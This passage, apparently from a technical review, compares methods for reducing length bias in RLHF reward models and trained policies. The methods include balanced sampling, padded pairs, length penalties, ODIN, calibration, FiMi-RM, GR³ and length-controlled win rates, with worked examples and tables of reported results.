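where the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the balancing goes. With a split of 60 to 40, a temperature of 1 gives about 55 to 45, and a temperature of 2 gives 52.5 to 47.5. The setting needs some care, because a temperature of 0.5 leaves the split almost unchanged and one of 0.1 widens it to 88 to 12.

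This version of balancing is easy to do because Zhang and colleagues train the small reward models on only 30% of the data, which leaves plenty of pairs of each kind to draw from. However, they sort pairs only by which answer is longer, not by how much, so the longer answer can still be preferred more often in pairs with large length gaps. They also combine the sampling with a length penalty, and their main ablation removes both at once. In a separate test with the penalty set to zero, the win rate of the final policy fell from 13.8% to 11.7%. The balanced sampling appears to have still been in place, which would mean it wasn't enough by itself.

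### How balanced pairs differ from padded pairs

Length-matched sampling changes how often longer answers win, but length and content still vary together within each remaining pair. This can make the reward model penalise length. Suppose that all 1,000 pairs in the toy dataset have the same length gap and that longer answers win 60% of them only because they contain more correct information. A reward model that detects this information needs no length bonus, so $w$ is zero. Dropping a third of the longer answers' wins at random multiplies their odds of winning by two thirds, whatever the two answers contain. The best weight on length becomes

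$$w_{\text{balanced}} = w + \ln\frac{400}{600} = w - 0.405.$$

Balancing thus turns a reward model with no length bias into one that prefers shorter answers when content is equal. It brings the length weight to zero only if length caused the whole skew. In real datasets, length probably caused part of the skew, but we can't tell how much from the win counts.

Later results fit this pattern. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) found that length balancing lowered both the correlation between reward and length and the overall accuracy, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. It also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

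A faithful padded pair with a tie label avoids the problem, since it moves the weight on length towards zero whether or not longer answers in the natural data deserved to win. Padded pairs can also be made where balancing leaves too few pairs. If the shorter answer won only two of the 50 pairs with the largest length gap, balancing keeps only four of them, while a rewriter can pad any answer in the dataset.

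But padding covers only the edits its designer chose. Kim and colleagues, for example, used one rewriter and a short list of edits. Language models also lengthen answers in other ways, such as with the section headings and undisputed background in the legal answers. Balanced and borrowed pairs include these features as often as they occur in the data, so nobody has to list them.

A developer can use both kinds of pair. Borrowed answers would cover artifacts that nobody has named, and padded ties would correct the weight on length where balancing has made it negative.

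## Length penalties and corrections to the score

Padded pairs and balanced data change what a reward model learns from. A length penalty leaves the training data alone and takes points off the score instead. In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer and $\lambda$ is the price of each word or token.

### One price for every word

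Suppose a reward model gives the 44-word answer about hard-boiled eggs a score of 1.00 and its faithful padded version, at 101 words, a score of 1.57. The padding adds 57 words and 0.57 points, so a penalty of 0.01 per word removes the gain exactly. A third answer, at 200 words, also explains how to recognise a spoiled egg and how to store peeled ones. Most readers prefer it, and the reward model gives it 2.20.

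| Answer | Words | Reward | Penalty | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Faithful padding | 101 | 1.57 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Fuller answer | 200 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

The penalty stops padding from raising the score, but it also makes the fuller answer lose to the original, which it deserved to beat. No single $\lambda$ gets both comparisons right, because the fuller answer wins only if $\lambda$ is below $1.20/156 \approx 0.0077$, and padding still raises the score when $\lambda$ is that low.

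If the reward model added 0.01 to the score for every word, regardless of the answer's length, the subtraction would remove exactly the length bonus, and the fuller answer's low score would be correct. The example assumes instead that the bonus per word shrinks as answers grow, so that 0.70 of the fuller answer's lead comes from length and 0.50 from content. A penalty can also be wrong when the bonus per word is constant. Reward models often use length as a proxy for useful detail they can't detect, and in those cases subtracting the bonus removes the only credit given for that detail.

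### Setting the price

Reward scores have no fixed scale, so a price that suits one reward model may be far too low for another. Singhal and colleagues tie it to the spread of the rewards:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{N}\right)s_R.$$

Here $N$ is the maximum desired answer length, and $s_R$ is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. The penalty per token is therefore $s_R/N$.

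*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the right price also depends on how closely reward and length move together. The price that leaves no linear relation between them in a batch is the regression slope,

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} = \rho\,\frac{s_R}{s_\ell},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length and $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. With a correlation of 0.72, as on WebGPT, and lengths that vary by 50 tokens, this is $s_R/69$. If $N$ were 200 tokens, the formula of Singhal and colleagues would remove only about a third of the trend. The slope also shifts during training as the policy's answers change. *ODIN* therefore treats the price in its own penalty experiments as a constant to be found by trial and error.

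### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, the method, avoids the penalty by giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality ($R_Q$) and one for length ($R_L$). Their sum has to predict the human choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A further term, given a weight of its own, pulls the two apart:

$$\big|\rho(R_Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(R_L,\ell).$$

One term of the loss is smallest when the quality score $R_Q$ has no correlation with length and the length score $R_L$ correlates perfectly with it. Another term keeps the weights behind the two scores orthogonal, so that they draw on different features of the answer. The developer then discards $R_L$ and trains the policy on $R_Q$ alone.

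The correlation covers all the answers in a training batch, across different prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt. The reward model could therefore reduce the correlation by lowering every score for prompts that attract long answers, while still rewarding length among answers to the same prompt.

Zero correlation also allows a curved relation, in which reward rises with length and then falls. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, rule this out by sorting answers into length bins and requiring the rewards in every bin to have the same distribution. Their loss is

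$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only when they are identical.

Wang and colleagues would ideally train on the same answer at different lengths, but they consider such examples very hard to create. Padded pairs are an attempt to create them. Matching distributions is a weaker requirement, but if the longer answers in the data are better on average, the reward model can meet it only by penalizing them for their length. Length-matched sampling has the same problem. A second version of the method compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones, so longer answers can keep a higher average reward if annotators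 chose them more often.

In PPO experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both versions had higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Wang and colleagues also had their reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. Shorter answers ranked higher as the weight of the MMD term in training increased.

### Fitting a curve instead of a line

A correction can also work on finished scores and follow whatever shape the bias has. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

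$$R(x,y) = R^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y)).$$

They estimate the bias at a given length by the average reward $\hat{r}$ of answers about that long. The corrected lead of answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) - \big[\hat{r}(\ell(y_1)) - \hat{r}(\ell(y_2))\big].$$

The simpler version takes a plain average over all answers within a set distance in length. The better one fits a line through the neighbouring points, weights the nearest ones most, and repeats the fit with less weight on outliers.

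Suppose answers of about 44, 101 and 200 words have average rewards of 1.00, 1.57 and 1.70. Subtracting these averages removes the padded egg answer's whole lead over the original but leaves the fuller answer with a lead of 0.50. The curve gets both comparisons right, which no single penalty per word could do. However, the method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If most 200-word answers in the batch were as useful as the fuller answer, their average reward would be 2.20, and the correction would remove its lead too.

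Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models and report an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench. They fitted each curve to the scores and lengths of the test answers, without using the labels. Strongly biased reward models improved most, and the correction hardly changed weakly biased ones. A fixed penalty, by contrast, takes the same amount off the scores of a reward model that never favoured length. Correcting the scores of 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

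*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, builds the curve into training. Its method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network then receives only the length of each answer and learns to produce a number $\hat{r}(\ell)$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, the reward model trains on

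$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big) + \big|\rho(R, \hat{r})\big|,$$

which keeps it predicting human choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps, so the curve keeps up with whatever bias remains.

The team trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues and tested them on about 5,000 more. In 58% of the test pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one.

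| Base model and method | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 27.6 |
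| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 20.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy differs little between the methods, because a preference for length improves accuracy on the larger group of pairs. The average of the two groups' accuracies is more informative. FiMi-RM raises it from 68.8% to 69.7% with Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% with Gemma, so the reward models did not become balanced just by guessing. The comparison is less fair to the plain length penalty, since a stronger one would have closed more of the gap between the groups.

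The fitted curve rises steeply and almost linearly until about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases dips slightly. A constant penalty per token that is large enough for short answers is therefore too large for long ones, as in the egg example. But part of the steep rise may reflect real differences in quality, because a 20-token answer often leaves out something the user needs. A network whose only input is length can't separate those differences from bias. The bend at 100 tokens may also be particular to these dialogues, whose answers are fairly short.

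### Length terms in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but it defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than the starting model did. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts $\alpha\,\ell(y)$ from the reward in the original RLHF objective and derives the matching DPO loss:

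$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \alpha\,\ell(y^+) - \alpha\,\ell(y^-)\right).$$

The term $\alpha\,\ell(y^+)$ discourages length despite its plus sign. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term adds 0.5 to the chosen answer's margin, so the policy learns less from the pair. At the start of training, the pair's gradient has a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.62 when the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter. Ordinary DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.50.

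The length term can also go into the labels instead of the loss. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample 16 answers to each prompt from a model already trained with DPO. They score each answer by its implicit reward minus $\alpha\,\ell(y)$, then use the best and worst as a new training pair. They search for the $\alpha$ that makes chosen and rejected answers equally long on average, which requires re-ranking the scored answers but no training run. Without the penalty, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer on average than the rejected ones. At $\alpha = 0.023$, they were 21 characters shorter. This $\alpha$ is 23 times the per-character penalty that Huang and colleagues used for their baseline, but the size of a penalty means little without reference to the reward it corrects.

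The result depends on the size of the penalty. Chen and colleagues report length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. When Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, was trained only on the new pairs, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 13.3% without the penalty, 18.9% with it, and 14.4% with the penalty doubled. Setting the penalty to equalize average length worked well here, but it assumes, as calibration does, that longer answers are no better on the whole.

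### Penalties during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy reacts to the penalty, and training can fail. Singhal and colleagues applied their penalty during PPO on three datasets. They also tried omitting long outputs, replacing every answer above a length limit with a random one from the same batch. For comparison, they tested two changes that don't refer to length: tripling the strength of the KL penalty and rescaling the rewards by their running mean and spread. Each percentage below is the win rate against ordinary PPO, and "failed" means that the reward didn't rise during training.

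| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% |
| Long outputs omitted | 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% | 46% | 41% |

Four of the six runs that directly targeted length failed. Variants such as a flat penalty above a length limit had similar problems, which stricter versions generally made worse. Singhal and colleagues take this as evidence of how much PPO depends on length. That fits WebGPT, where only 2% of the reward gain had come without longer answers, so a policy that couldn't lengthen its answers had little to gain. It fits Stack less well, because about half of the gain there came at similar length. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length, so the controls may have affected most of them.

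Length penalties can still work. *ODIN* subtracted a constant penalty per token from the reward in both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without PPO's value network. With both algorithms, the penalty improved the best win score available at a given answer length. Training on ODIN's quality score instead improved it more, although limited computing power meant fewer runs with the penalty.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found a different problem when it subtracted a length penalty from the reward in GRPO. At every penalty strength tested, the policy quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, and the subtracted penalty counts equally in groups of good and bad answers, so shorter answers are rewarded even when every answer in the group is useless.

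The paper's own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), multiplies instead:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell(y)/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the answers in the group. At $\alpha = 0.33$, the setting for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. One half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Between those last two lengths, the difference is 0.23 points for answers with a reward of 0.9 but only 0.03 for answers with a reward of 0.1. A policy thus gains little from brevity until its answers are good.

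Multiplying a reward by a length penalty works only if the reward is positive, since shrinking a negative score would raise it. For chat, GR³ therefore passes the difference between each answer's score and a reference answer's score through the logistic function, which puts the reward between 0 and 1. The protection for weak answers also fails when every answer in a group earns the same low reward, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels that reward and leaves only the differences in length.

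The team chooses the largest $\alpha$ at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would still score at least the group's average in nearly all groups (99.9%, for example). No positive $\alpha$ can keep every top answer from falling below average, because when most answers in a group have the maximum reward, the longest of them must score below average.

For chat, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost less than 0.3% of its reward. A penalty that small can matter only between answers with nearly equal rewards. Near-ties become common late in training, when most answers clearly beat the reference and the logistic function levels off near 1. This would explain why answers in the chat experiments first grew longer and then shrank. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with 90.6 with ordinary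 GRPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 55.8%, compared with 53.5%.

How a method measures relative length also matters. A 2025 method by Arora and Zanette penalises correct answers according to how many standard deviations they are above the group's average length. On easy questions, all the answers are about equally long, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. In the GR³ team's tests, a small model trained this way scored 76.0% or 60.5% on MATH500, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. When asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, the model trained with the penalty wrote one line of faulty reasoning and gave the wrong answer.

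### A price that depends on the question

Most of these corrections treat a request for a definition and a request for a tutorial alike. Bu and colleagues consider this the reason why they lower accuracy. Their adaptive method keeps separate scores for quality and length, as ODIN does, but adds a third output that reads only the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = R_Q(x,y) + p(x)\,R_L(x,y).$$

The weight $p(x)$ determines how much length counts for that question. If it is zero, only the quality score remains, as in ODIN. The reward model learns the weight from the human choices in the training data, so nobody has to sort the questions by hand. The extra outputs add 0.75% to the computing time for each answer.

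On WebGPT, with a reward model built on Vicuna-7B, the adaptive method was the most accurate.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by which answer had won, not by what the question called for. The table therefore can't show that the method recognises questions that need a long answer. The method does perform better overall, averaging 61.5% across the two groups, against 58.2% for the ordinary reward model and 57.9% for ODIN.

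In a second, more direct test, Bu and colleagues changed the lengths of answers in pairs on four topics (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice) and measured how much accuracy depended on whether the chosen answer was the one made longer. With the adaptive method, this dependence was roughly in line with how strongly length was linked to human ratings in each topic, while with ODIN it stayed low. Four topics are a small sample, but the result supports the idea that a reward model can learn when length matters.

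The gain over ordinary training did not carry over to other base models. The adaptive method reached 63.3% accuracy with Llama-3-8B, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary reward model, and 62.9% with Vicuna-13B, compared with 63.3%. The adaptive method still beat ODIN by three to four points on both. It therefore avoids most of ODIN's loss of accuracy but does not reliably improve on an uncorrected reward model.

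### Penalties and padded pairs compared

| Method | Extra data | Main choice | Role of the prompt | Can it tell padding from detail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | Price per token | None | No |
| Post-hoc calibration | A batch of scored answers | Width of the averaging window | None | No |
| ODIN, FiMi-RM | None | Weight of the correlation terms | No allowance for length by question | Only as far as ordinary pairs teach it |
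| GR³ | None | $\alpha$ | Group average sets the scale | No |
| Adaptive method | None | Weights of several loss terms | Sets the weight on length | Only as far as ordinary pairs teach it |
| Padded pairs | Rewritten answers | Labels and number of pairs | Same prompt on both sides | Yes, if the edits are faithful |

Penalties save less on data than the table suggests. At the prices Reber and colleagues paid for rewriting, a thousand padded answers should cost a few dollars. Checking the rewrites and retraining the reward model costs more. A penalty avoids both steps, but it may need a new coefficient for each reward model, and finding one can take several reinforcement learning runs. Padded pairs with tie labels carry less risk of overcorrection, because adding too many does not push the weight on length below zero.

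GR³ adapts to the prompt only through the policy's own answers, so if all the answers in a group are equally padded, none is penalized relative to the others. The adaptive method does take the question into account, but its length score is trained to track token count. When it predicts that a question needs a long answer, it may reward filler as much as facts.

Any correction based only on length takes almost the same amount off the scores of the faithful padded egg answer and the leaky one, although only the leaky one adds useful advice. A reward model trained on padded pairs takes the text itself as input and could learn to score the two differently. There is little evidence so far that it does, since training on the 1,000 padded pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the preference for length without clearly improving agreement with people on individual answers.

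Padded answers can also improve a penalty without retraining. Calibration infers the length bonus from natural answers, so it must assume that longer answers are no better. Scoring faithful copies padded to 100, 200 and 400 words would measure the bonus directly, because the content stays the same. RATE's double rewrite could remove the effect of the rewriter's style. In the egg example, the measured bonus would be 0.70 points at 200 words, and subtracting it would leave the fuller answer with the 0.50 points that came from its content.

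## How far answer length falls in the trained policy

A corrected reward model is useful only if the policy trained with it writes less padding. To measure the change, a researcher needs three average lengths on the same prompts: before optimisation, after training with the ordinary reward, and after training with the corrected one. The share of length inflation that the correction removes is

$$S = \frac{L_{\text{ordinary}} - L_{\text{corrected}}}{L_{\text{ordinary}} - L_{\text{start}}}.$$

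On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues started from a model that averaged 100 tokens per answer. Ordinary PPO raised the average to 230 tokens, but PPO with a reward model trained on randomly paired answers raised it to only 139. The correction removed 91 of the 130 added tokens, or 70%.

A share above 100% means the corrected policy writes shorter answers than the starting model, and a negative share means the correction made answers even longer than ordinary training did. The share is undefined when ordinary training leaves length unchanged. It is meaningless when ordinary training changes length by only a few tokens, because dividing by such a small number turns even a small difference into a large percentage.

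Removing all the length inflation may not be the right goal, since the starting model may answer too briefly. One WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails, but also explained at length why a magnet wouldn't separate the other three mixtures. Some of that extra text is useful, and an average token count doesn't measure how much.

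### What else changes the length

The KL penalty can affect length as much as the reward model does. Suppose the starting model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the reward is simply $b$ points per token. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective reweights each answer's probability in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$, which moves the average length to

$$L_{\text{start}} + \frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

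Halving the length bonus $b$ therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty strength $\beta$. A fair test of a corrected reward model has to keep both $\beta$ and the overall scale of the rewards fixed, because shrinking every reward also shrinks $b$.

Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty on WebGPT without changing the reward model, and the average length after PPO fell from 230 tokens to 120. That removes 85% of the inflation, while the formula predicts a smaller drop, to about 143 tokens. On RLCD, the same change had almost no effect, so PPO runs don't reliably reach the optimum the formula describes.

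Output caps can hide length inflation. In the same experiments, evaluation capped answers at 256 tokens, and answers on Stack averaged 257 tokens after ordinary PPO. Nearly every answer must have hit the cap, so their uncapped length is unknown. Two of the three Stack answers printed in the paper break off mid-sentence.

Which method gives shorter answers can also depend on the unit of length. In the Gemma2-9B experiments in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the answers selected by ODIN were shorter on average than those selected with a length penalty when measured in characters (684 against 712), but longer when measured in tokens (168 against 158). Long words, code and unusual symbols change the number of characters per token.

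### Length-controlled win rate

Shorter answers are an improvement only if they are still good. Researchers usually test this with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer to an opponent's. The judge is normally another language model and may favour longer answers, so researchers often also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

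The benchmark AlpacaEval calculates it with a logistic regression on three factors: which model wrote the answer, how the lengths compare, and how difficult the instruction is. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\, g(\Delta \ell) + \psi\, d_x\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the policy's advantage over its opponent, $g(\Delta \ell)$ is a normalised length difference that equals zero when the lengths match, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$. The regression estimates $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from the judge's choices. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. If two models are equally good but the first gains 0.5 from writing longer answers, its raw win rate is 62% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

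Training can raise a policy's raw win rate while lowering its length-controlled win rate. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, which had no length control, from 66.6 to 85.8, but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.1% to 33.9%. The benchmarks use different prompts, so length control may not explain the whole discrepancy, but the policy's AlpacaEval answers had grown from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

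The regression can misclassify the value of useful detail as length bias, as can the length corrections to reward scores. The estimate is also less reliable when one model's answers are nearly always much shorter than the other's, because there are few comparisons at equal length and the regression has to extrapolate.

Some papers use "win rate" for a different quantity. Wang and colleagues calculate it as 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a policy that wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40 scores 70.

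### Balanced data and changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues report the starting length for all three of their datasets, so the share of length removed can be calculated for every run with a result. The table gives average lengths in tokens, with that share in brackets.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length-balanced data | – | 148 (202%) | 82 (34%) |
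| Random pairing added | 139 (70%) | 256 (2%) | 112 (−51%) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 (68%) | 244 (24%) | 97 (−9%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (63%) |
| Long outputs omitted | 127 (79%) | – | – |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (85%) | 250 (13%) | 97 (−9%) |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (78%) | 249 (15%) | 82 (34%) |

The dashes for the length penalty and for omitting long outputs mark failed training runs, so they make the results look better than they are.

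With balanced data on Stack, the policy's answers were 27% shorter than the starting model's and beat those of ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The 202% share is an overestimate because the cap hides part of the inflation. If ordinary PPO's answers would have averaged 400 tokens without the cap, the share would be 128%. Random pairing on Stack had a similar win rate, 58%, but its answers averaged 256 tokens, so long answers were evidently not necessary for a high win rate on this dataset.

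| Win rate against ordinary PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced data | – | 57% | 44% |
| Random pairing added | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The reward model's correlation with length poorly predicted the length of the policy's answers. On WebGPT, random pairing halved the correlation and training on low-confidence pairs barely changed it, yet the two policies wrote answers of almost the same length. On RLCD, random pairing also lowered the correlation, but answers became longer than under ordinary PPO. One reason may be that correlation measures how closely reward and length move together, whereas the policy responds to the size of the bonus, $b$, relative to the KL penalty.

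DPO, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, also lengthened answers in these experiments, but less than PPO did. Its policies averaged 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### Borrowed answers and fitted curves

*RRM*, which adds answers from other prompts to the training pairs, compares its reward model with an ordinary one in both best-of-N selection and DPO. It measures length in characters and uses GPT-4 as the opponent.

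| Policy and reward model | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, ordinary | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Best-of-8, borrowed answers | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Best-of-64, ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Best-of-64, borrowed answers | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| DPO, ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO, ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| DPO, borrowed answers | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

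Borrowed answers shortened the DPO policy's answers by 29% relative to the ordinary DPO policy, and the best-of-8 answers by 42%. Without the starting model's average length, these percentages can't be used to calculate what share of the length inflation was removed.

The best-of-N results are good evidence that the new reward model selects for something other than length. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 gives a reward model more chances to pick extreme answers. With borrowed answers, the average length stayed at 1,770 characters after this increase, while the raw win rate rose by almost ten points.

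Among the DPO policies, the one trained with ODIN gave the shortest answers. Its raw win rate was four points lower than that of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, but its length-controlled win rate was almost 15 points higher. The policy trained with borrowed answers improved on the ordinary one by both measures.

The experiments with FiMi-RM, which fits a curve to the length bias, also give no average answer length for the starting model. Each cell shows the trained model's average answer length in tokens, followed by its length-controlled win rate against the starting model.

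| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 148, 68.3% | 179, 62.9% | 254, 58.6% | 267, 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 144, 69.2% | 158, 62.7% | 227, 57.7% | 250, 57.8% |
| ODIN | 115, 71.4% | 168, 63.5% | 244, 58.9% | 214, 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 125, 72.6% | 123, 66.7% | 174, 62.2% | 189, 59.5% |

With DPO, FiMi-RM shortened answers by about 30% on both base models and had the highest length-controlled win rate. ODIN's results varied much more: it shortened the DPO answers by 4% with Qwen and 20% with Gemma, compared with 35% in the *RRM* experiments. The papers used different base models, preference data and training prompts, so a percentage from one paper is weak evidence of how the method would rank in another.

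### Rescaled rewards in GRPO

The chat experiments with GR³, which multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length, include all three averages. Lengths are in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Ordinary GRPO | GR³ | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 859 | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 | 99% |
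| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 765 | 101% |

Output caps are unlikely to distort these figures much, since evaluation allowed up to 8,192 tokens. Quality didn't suffer. With the smaller model, GR³ matched ordinary GRPO on Arena-Hard-Auto (85.9 against 85.8) and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 44.1%, ten points above ordinary GRPO and four above the starting model.

The share of length inflation removed also depends on when training stops. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, answers under ordinary GRPO kept growing throughout the 400 training steps, so a longer run would probably have produced more inflation to remove. With GR³, answers grew longer at first and then shortened, so a measurement halfway through would have made the method look less effective than it did at the end.

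Optimising against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B doubled the length of the answers. This is surprising because *One Bias After Another* found almost no correlation between reward and length when it tested models from the same series, Skywork's second, on ordinary answers to the same prompt. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so even a small bonus for length could have had a large effect. The longer answers may also have covered more points that the reward model scores highly for their content. In either case, a reward model whose scores show little correlation with length on a fixed set of answers can still produce a much wordier policy.

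### Padded pairs in PPO

Kim and colleagues trained policies with the reward models they had fine-tuned on edited pairs. All the policies started from OpenLLaMA-3B after supervised fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Policy | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before supervised fine-tuning | 1,385 | 9.9% | 8.5% |
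| Starting model for PPO | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, edited pairs (first policy) | 1,072 | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| PPO, edited pairs (second policy) | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

Ordinary PPO did not lengthen the answers, so there was no inflation to remove. For the second policy, the formula for the share of inflation removed gives 930 divided by −13, or about −7,200%, which is meaningless. The experiment does show that answers became 46% to 48% shorter than the starting model's. Supervised fine-tuning had lengthened answers earlier, raising the average from 1,385 to 2,061.

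Ordinary PPO left length unchanged, which is odd because its reward model strongly favoured longer answers. An output cap could explain this. The paper calls its lengths token counts, but a model fine-tuned on sequences of at most 512 tokens is unlikely to average 2,061 tokens per answer. If the figures are characters, 2,061 is roughly 480 tokens at the characters-per-token ratio in the FiMi-RM experiments, which is close to 512 once a short prompt is added. The starting model may already have been writing up to a length limit, leaving PPO no room to lengthen its answers.

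The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, from 19% to 36–37%, while the raw win rate rose by only two to four points. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the adjustment for length. The raw result is easier to trust, and it shows that answers about half as long won at least as often. But the raw gain is small compared with the variation between runs. The starting model's raw win rate ranged from 21.7% to 31.6%, and the best run with ordinary PPO (29.1%) nearly matched the worst run with edited pairs (29.3%).

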